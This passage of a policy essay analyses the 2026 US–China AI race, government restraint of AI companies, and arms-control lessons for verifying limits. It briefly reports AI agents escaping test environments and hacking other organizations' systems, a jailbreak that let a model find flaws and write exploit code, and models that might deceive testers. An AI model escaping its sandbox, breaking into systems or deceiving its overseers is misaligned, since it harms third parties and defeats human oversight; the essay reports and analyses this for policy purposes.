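| Controls with the usual smuggling | 10 times | 12–24 months |
| The same, with safety rules costing 2% | 9.8 times | 3–6 days shorter |
| The same, with ten rules costing 10% each | 3.9 times | 7–14 months |
| Advanced chip sales to China | 1.7 times | 3–6 months |

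These estimates in months are too high. Alexander put America's actual advantage at about tenfold, when China was trailing by much less than a year. If a tenfold advantage is worth six to nine months, safety rules that cost 2% shorten the lead by about two days. The ranking does not change, and it is awkward for anyone who opposes safety rules because of China but supports selling chips to China. Alexander gives the example of David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser.

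Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased weights, which makes theft harder, and chips that reveal their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander also hopes American caution would strengthen the position of people in China who want more caution there.

But he estimated the cost of rules that make nobody wait. If companies had to finish four months of testing before training their next model, the lead would shrink by up to four months, however little the testers charged. If only the release had to wait, the lead would survive, but employees would keep using a model that nobody had finished testing. Some rules barely reduce the lead because they add almost no time to correct problems. A large lead is needed only for rules that add more time.

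Day-to-day safeguards also cost money. Amodei reports that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. He worries that companies will drop such filters to save money unless a law requires them, which is the same problem as with A and B.

### Would controls push China to race?

Some critics argue that chip controls encourage China to build its own chips and to do more with fewer of them. Alexander answers that China wants to make its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. He also asks whether the critics would like much stricter safety rules in America, since these would make chips scarcer for American companies and, by the same reasoning, strengthen them. He says the critics lose interest in the argument when he asks this.

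This argument is persuasive about chips, but the controls might still push China into a race for superintelligence. Alexander thinks China tolerates being a year or two behind because it doesn't really believe in superintelligence. As long as that is true, the United States can give up part of its lead for safety with little risk that China will rush past it, but American speeches about winning could convince China's leaders to take superintelligence seriously.

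The adversarial tone of the argument may do more harm than export controls. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticizes Amodei's June essay for presenting cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that wall themselves off from autocracies. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz supports export controls but does not think an aggressively adversarial framing will lead to good outcomes.

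A longer lead could also be dangerous if China did come to believe in superintelligence. Like Katzke and Futerman, Aschenbrenner expected a country that was falling behind to have a strong reason to attack, including during the months the leader had set aside for testing. He proposed offering China a deal once the outcome was clear, but China would have the least reason to trust the offer then, because nothing would force the winner to honor it.

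### Who would spend the lead?

The argument's greatest weakness is that the leader may not use its lead for safety. For each month it spends on testing, it gives up a month of military and commercial advantage. A government that wanted the lead because it feared China will probably still fear China when it has to decide whether to give up that advantage.

A close follower makes this worse. Anthropic warns that in a neck-and-neck race companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate them. That is a good reason to want a longer lead, but it also gives the leader an excuse not to use the lead it has. Aschenbrenner thought a two-month lead left no margin and a two-year lead was healthy. Six to nine months falls between the two, and unless officials say in advance what lead would be enough, they can always say the current lead is too short.

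It is discouraging that Washington refused to slow down in September 2026 even though Bessent was telling Curi and Caputo at the time that the United States remained the leader in AI. Beijing was no more receptive, and its Foreign Ministry warned against "fear-mongering". Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that he never thought a lead of less than a year was enough, but the companies' appeal was a real chance to use a few months of the lead for safety.

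Lawmakers could make the decision ahead of time. Under Amodei's June proposal, the government could keep any company's model off the market if it failed a test, so a rival one month behind would have to pass the same tests. Officials would still have to use that power while under pressure to stay ahead, and the law would need to cover training as well as release to hold back the most dangerous work. In January Amodei wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation, and he blamed the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn.

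## Whether governments restrain AI companies

People who see commercial competition as the main pressure on safety usually argue that it is easier to relieve than state rivalry, because the US government has authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In June 2026 the government showed that it can take a frontier model off the market in a few hours. But it has also punished a company for limiting what the military could do with its models, and it has never limited how fast companies train new ones.

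### What governments can do to an AI company

The United States has no licensing law requiring companies to get permission before they train or release an AI model. The legal site Just Security argued that the president would need an existing statute or a new one from Congress to impose licensing, and that courts would quickly stop him otherwise.

Liability law makes companies pay for harm they cause. The prospect of paying gives a company a reason to consider damage to outsiders when choosing its speed, which shrinks the hazard externality. But no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. The Trump administration has mostly tried to narrow liability. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under President Biden, to ensure that their theories of liability did not burden AI innovation too much. In June 2026,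 however, Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize computer crimes committed with AI agents. American hacking law mostly punishes deliberate break-ins, so it is better suited to a criminal who uses an agent than to a developer whose agent escapes from a test.

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In February 2026, Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic remove safeguards from its models.

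Governments can also control exports and choose whom they buy from. Washington used both powers against Anthropic in 2026, with very different aims.

### The June order on early access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find flaws in software. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Developers and officials choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

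A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for testing, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If a round of testing takes four months, 90 days would cover three quarters of it and 30 days only one quarter. The classified tests also measure only hacking ability, so a model could be deceptive or hard to correct without the government noticing.

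Some early testing took place without the order. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that since 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's testing center examine their models before release. The institute opposes any formal government checkpoint for releases, arguing that a later administration would use it as a political weapon.

Trump's order included a clause ruling out any mandatory license for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced two off the market.

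### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, the department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic sold to the public with more safeguards. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the problem was. Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, that let Fable 5 look for flaws in software. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon workable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026), the company replied that the method had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models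 could also find. By the end of the month, Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman noted, the company had acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. That is more serious than the first statement suggested, but it doesn't settle whether Sacks's description was right.

The order came quickly, but the law behind it was not fully settled. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can also impose a license requirement by letter, without public comment, as it had done with chips. Nobody had used these rules to control access to an AI model before. They apply most clearly to a model's weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive. It was far from clear that using a model over the internet counts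 as an export, and in January the House had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. Controlling only the weights would have let customers keep using the model but denied access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

About two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocks the behavior Amazon found and sends the blocked requests to an older model. It had also agreed to work with the government on rules for future models and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

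The best evidence that governments can restrain competing AI companies is a case in which an outside tester found a fault in an Anthropic model. The government kept the model off the market, in effect forcing Anthropic to fix the fault before selling it again. But the fault concerned misuse by customers, and the order did not stop Anthropic from training its next model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. On that account, the delay was at least partly meant to give the government time to protect itself from the model.

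The order also covered only one company. Anthropic argued that holding everyone to the same standard would halt nearly all new releases, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to apply it to other models with comparable hacking ability. Restricting a single company sends its customers to its rivals, although OpenAI soon had to wait as well.

### A licensing system without a licensing law

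OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and had not expected such tight limits. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported the company's complaint that the process "keeps the best tools" from the people who need them. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

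OpenAI agreed to the limits voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner, the technology policy chief at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls this a licensing system that is "voluntary in name only." Officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without authority from Congress. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to block a dangerous model, but he fears favoritism. For example, a president could give one party's campaign early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company's release while a rival his family had invested in went ahead.

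This is hard to rule out because the rules are secret. The administration finished the framework that the June order called for by its 1 August deadline, but would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In November, the administration refused to hand over key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

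In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing their models with other governments. British government testers also examine American models, so if the framework kept them out, fewer outsiders would look for faults.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blames the confusion on officials who dismissed the risks and so hired no experts to prepare. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. When the standard is secret, a company can't plan its testing around it and may do better to spend the time building relationships with officials.

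On the other side, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The delays so far have lasted 18 and 12 days. Even if the longer one had held up the next model as well as the release, it would have used up at most a tenth of an American lead of six to nine months. Both delays were also far shorter than the four months that a long round of testing might need.

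Graylin and Rosenwasser, also writing for Lawfare, think export controls are the wrong tool because they cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. The two favor domestic regulation instead, and argue from the examples of China and European states that it need not stifle competition.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he now prefers for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each promised four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

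1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who tests the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

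Trump's voluntary AI safety pact carries no penalties. He called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

The accord also doesn't limit speed, so Gan predicts that it will not slow the race. The four layers don't reduce any company's reward for arriving first. If the audits made safety research 25% more productive and the companies kept their old speed, the probability of catastrophe in his model would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies would respond by raising the share of their computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the probability would fall only to 66%. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding, but each company would still choose its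 own speed.

Gan's model leaves out the possibility that an auditor finds a serious fault and persuades the board to hold back an AI model. This is the accord's best chance of gaining time, and it depends on directors being willing to give up some of their lead over a rival that is weeks behind. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company is sometimes willing to do this, but OpenAI made that decision before it signed the accord.

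### The European Commission's powers

European rules are public and apply to every company that sells general-purpose models in the EU, including Chinese companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web describes these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

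Fines on this scale would do little to slow a race. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would risk a $1.5 billion fine. In Gan's main case, a company that delays by a month on its own gives up 2.75% of its expected payoff. For a company worth $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in May, that would be about $27 billion. Losing access to the European market is a bigger threat, but the company could still train its next model in the United States.

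The first real test of whether governments will restrain AI companies may come soon. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Agents from both companies had escaped their test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission would have no power over a model until a company put it on the market, and the break-ins happened before that stage.

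Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, after the June restrictions, some European politicians called Washington's ability to shut off the company's models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. If they follow through, one government's restraint of an AI company will have added a competitor.

### State laws and Congress

The main binding American laws on frontier AI safety are state laws, but neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act limits how fast companies can develop AI.

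Washington has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to reject a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order to discourage state rules that conflict with his lighter approach (summarized by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so he directed his advisers to work with Congress on a national framework that would override them.

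In 2026 members of Congress began to trade the two goals against each other. Another law firm, Spencer Fane, describes a federal bill that would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report on their models, submit to independent verification and protect whistleblowers. In exchange, states would lose the power to enforce their own frontier safety laws for three years. If companies released a new generation of models every five months, they would release seven in that time.

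Anthropic also circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That is a harder test to meet than the one in Amodei's June proposal, which would have let the government block a model that failed an independent assessment. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

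In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local contests, but judged strong legislation much more likely than before. Campaign groups backed by the industry did poorly, while those that favor safety did well. Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

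### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They later disagreed about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

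A federal judge in San Francisco suspended the first designation in March and set it aside on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its statements. She also noted that officials were still discussing work with the company on Mythos, which made it hard to believe they feared sabotage. Axios expected the government to appeal.

In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a conflict, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national-security risk. The court delayed the ruling from taking effect, and Anthropic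 said it was considering another challenge, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has won against one designation, but the ruling on the other supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. A buyer with that worry can switch suppliers, and the San Francisco judge agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. But the designation also kept Anthropic's models out of other companies' defense work.

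The day after the government moved against Anthropic, OpenAI signed a contract for classified work. Whatever the terms of that contract, other companies could see that insisting on limits might lose them a customer to a competitor. Government buying can therefore work like the commercial market, where a company loses business if it alone is careful. This pressure is limited, though, since Anthropic kept its two restrictions and investors still valued it at $965 billion two months after the designation.

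### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

With no government limiting how fast they develop AI, companies might try to agree on limits themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing and many agreed cuts in output, without considering their benefits. They weigh the benefits of others, including many joint standards, against the harm to competition. A court could see a promise by three companies not to train a larger model for six months as either a safety standard or an agreed cut in output. If the companies wrongly judge the promise to be legal, they face prosecution and lawsuits for triple damages.

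Their best defense would be that the race itself is dangerous, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar argument. In a case decided in 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defense that competition is itself unreasonable. Amodei's case for pacing rests partly on the claim that commercial competition makes AI less safe, so his lawyers would have to distinguish it from the engineers' case.

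Even the accord, which does not limit the speed of AI development, carries some antitrust risk. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that this may raise antitrust concerns. The president's signature does not exempt the companies from competition law.

A company can legally slow down on its own, and companies can lobby together for a law that slows them all. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a public offer to slow down if a rival does the same could sometimes be enough to stop a race. Such an offer is legally riskier, though, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat an invitation to collude as illegal even if nobody accepts it.

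Congress could pass an antitrust exemption for agreements between AI companies on the pace of development. The president may already have narrower authority under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this provision during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. An agreement to slow AI would fit the provision poorly, because Congress designed it mainly to help industry produce more for national defense.

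## Whether anything restrains governments

Congress could let AI companies slow down together, but no one has similar authority over the US and Chinese governments. States have still often accepted limits on dangerous technologies because they had signed treaties, feared retaliation or depended on foreign suppliers, or because courts, legislatures or voters at home forced them to stop.

### What arms treaties achieved

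The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited several kinds of weapon by treaty, with very different results.

| Agreement | Limit | How each side checked the other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Its own sensors, such as aircraft sampling the air for fallout | Both sides moved their tests underground |
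| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly ran the largest such program in history |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Up to 18 inspections a year | Both sides met the limit in 2018; the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 |

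In 1958 negotiators hoped to ban all nuclear tests, but nobody could reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake without visiting the site. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered no more than three, so in 1963 they banned only the tests that each could detect without inspections. The treaty kept a lot of fallout out of the air but did little to slow warhead development, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it. A ban on releasing dangerous AI models that still allowed training them would be fairly easy to check, but it might similarly do little to slow the race to develop them inside laboratories.

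The Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but had no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program through a network of institutes that looked civilian and employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had little firm evidence of it until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program three years later. Cheating was hard to detect partly because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. A ban on training certain AI models would pose a similar problem, since a data center serving customers looks much like one training a forbidden model.

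The missile treaties worked better because inspectors could count large objects. For years, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory. But the only real penalty for cheating was that the other side could leave the treaty. The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 and withdrew five years later. Under New START, inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty then expired without a successor, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals with no binding limit.

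Treaties can also take too long. The test ban took five years to negotiate. If AI companies released a new generation of models every five months, they would release 12 generations in that time. Governments can move faster when their leaders want to. Once Kennedy and Khrushchev settled for a partial ban, their negotiators finished it in less than two weeks.

Hatz describes an earlier and more ambitious attempt, the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946 and which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. They say the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded because the superpowers could by then destroy each other. If they are right, Beijing will probably reject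 any AI agreement designed to keep America permanently ahead.

### When proving compliance is dangerous

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their government plan an attack.

Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to a government in money saved and danger avoided. Light inspections would catch cheating 20% of the time and reveal military secrets worth 2. Thorough inspections would catch it 70% of the time but reveal secrets worth 12. If the rival wants at least a 50% chance of catching a cheat, light inspections are too weak, and thorough ones would reveal secrets worth more than the treaty. Neither government will sign, even though both want the limit. A new method that caught 60% of cheating and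 revealed secrets worth only 4 would make an agreement possible. Spy satellites did something similar in the 1970s, when each superpower could count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had a reason to obstruct UN weapons inspectors even where he had nothing to hide, because American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998, those services were among the targets.

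Inspections could expose more sensitive information for AI than for missiles. Someone who learns where a missile silo is cannot copy the missile from that knowledge, but an inspector with deep access to a data center might learn how to copy the model inside it. An agreement would need methods that confirm chips are not being used for prohibited work and reveal little else.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

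Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists aircraft, beef and soybeans but doesn't mention AI.

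Treasury Secretary Bessent counted planned talks on "AI protocols" among the Beijing trip's three most important achievements. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, described the planned talks as a chance to end a two-year freeze in official talks on AI safety, last held in May 2024. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found that they meant different things by "strategic stability".

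Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, had a firmer outcome. Beforehand, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026)). Both governments then announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue session for November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). According to the White House text, the dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)).

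The US and China agreed to a superintelligence dialogue and an incident channel, but they did not agree to limit any model, admit any inspector or penalize anyone. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

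The channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese power stations, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline for a similar reason in June 1963. But without a definition, each government can decide for itself what to report. A government may prefer to say nothing, since reporting an escape reveals both a powerful model and a weakness in its security.

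On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant. In the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. That account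 does not mention any agreement on guardrails.

The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement between the leaders, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would widen a 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account doesn't mention such an agreement, although one would fit Xi's remark about human control. The agreement would limit how armies use AI, not how fast companies build it, so it would add no correction time. Bessent said that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and that American labs needed to keep their lead.

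On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' positions. Xi sounds readier to cooperate, but China has committed to no more than America has. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations before the two countries agree on anything more precise.

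### What checking an AI limit would take

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sets out what two governments would need to verify a real limit. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which has long argued for stopping the race to superintelligence. His plan caps the computing power that anyone may use to train a model:

1. Each government moves every large cluster of AI chips into data centers that inspectors can monitor.
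2. Devices in those data centers check that nobody is using the chips for forbidden training.
3. Officials track new chips from the factory, so that none reach a secret site.
4. Governments restrict research that would let people train powerful models with less computing power.
5. Each government lets its rivals confirm all of this.

The plan targets training because it is much easier to detect than the use of a trained model. A frontier model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Chips are also easier to control than germs because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers.

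The cap gets weaker as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. At the slow rate, it would take about 1,100 chips after two years and 370 after three. At the fast rate, it would take about 167 after one year and three after two, too few for inspectors to find. An agreement meant to last more than a few months therefore has to restrict research as well.

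Research is harder to inspect than hardware. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. This might work because few people can advance the frontier, and a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret. But inspectors would learn much less from interviews if AI systems were doing the research.

Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, it may be impossible to prove that every copy is gone. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use chips, even in small clusters, as well as how they train models.

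Barnett lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He considers a refusal to accept foreign inspections reversible, since a later government can change its mind. The five he rates almost impossible to reverse are continued algorithmic progress, radically new training methods, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of AI that can act autonomously. Governments could therefore become willing to restrain AI only after they had lost the means to do so, and Barnett doubts that they would recognize that point when it came.

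The argument is strongest for governments that want near certainty. A less demanding agreement might satisfy governments that would accept the 32% chance of detection in Gan's example. The rate also matters a great deal, because at the slow estimate it would take more than seven years for 10,000 chips to shrink to three. But the direction is the same at either rate, and some of Washington's policies could make verification harder. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the American chips they are allowed to buy while China builds its own supply. If it succeeds, inspectors will need access to chip factories in China as well as those of America's partners.

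### Threatening to sabotage a rival

States that cannot trust a treaty might rely on threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hatz describes it as an adaptation of mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dares to launch a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a government that tried to dominate its rivals through superintelligence would expect them to sabotage the project. They might start by spying on it and corrupting its training runs, then attack its power supply, and finally bomb its data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat already exists, and they want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond and by building data centers far from cities.

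The threat of sabotage restrains a government only if sabotage is likely enough. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 40, winning the race at 100 and a sabotaged attempt at −50. It gains from racing as long as the chance of sabotage is below 40%. To sabotage the project, the rival has to notice it, decide to attack it and succeed. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 80% and 60%, the chance of sabotage is 38%, and the government races.

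Critics at RAND and elsewhere have doubted each step. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a government might not notice that a company's models had begun to improve themselves on chips the company already owned. The company could also spread its work over many sites or keep copies of a model, so an attack might delay it by only a few months. And bombing the territory of a nuclear power could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

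The historical record partly supports the critics. The United States studied ways of attacking China's nuclear program before China's first bomb test in 1964, but let the test go ahead. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is more plausible. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, although it only delayed Iran's nuclear program.

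But deterrence doesn't need certainty. In the example, a government that raised its estimate of the rival's willingness to attack from 80% to 90% would put the chance of sabotage at 43% and hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors can also point out that their proposal needs no treaty.

The threat could make AI development safer or more dangerous. If it deterred a race, developers would have more time to correct mistakes. If it failed, the threatened company would have a reason to hide its work, keep outside testers away and finish before the rival noticed. Governments could reduce that danger by letting each other see their largest projects, but this would require many of the same checks as an agreement.

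### Allies and suppliers

Governments also give way to countries they depend on. In 1956 the United States refused to support the British pound until Britain withdrew its troops from the Suez Canal. In the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. In both cases the state that yielded was much weaker and relied on the other for money or protection.

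American AI development depends on chips from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. Those governments could in principle withhold supplies from a reckless American project, but they rely on American military protection or technology. As a result, Washington usually pressures them instead, as when it persuaded the Netherlands to keep its most advanced machines out of China.

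China has shown that a supplier can force a concession even from the United States. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic devices need, in response to American tariffs. That autumn the two countries agreed to a trade truce, and Washington suspended a new export rule for a year. But Beijing was seeking relief from tariffs and export controls, and neither government has used its control of supplies to make the other develop AI more safely.

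Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, under which member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and restrict the supply of inputs such as chips to countries outside the group. The benefits would give outsiders a reason to join. But as with the nuclear regime, such a club risks dividing the world into a few countries that have the technology and many that don't. It would also restrain the United States only if the country chose to regulate itself.

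### Courts, legislatures and voters

Pressure from citizens has sometimes restrained governments. After an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated Japanese fishermen in 1954, fear of fallout spread, and scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Public pressure helped Kennedy win a test ban treaty, which the Senate approved by 80 votes to 19. But the treaty took nine years, and parents could understand the harm from fallout. It is harder to campaign against an AI model that deceives its testers, because the danger is less obvious to the public.

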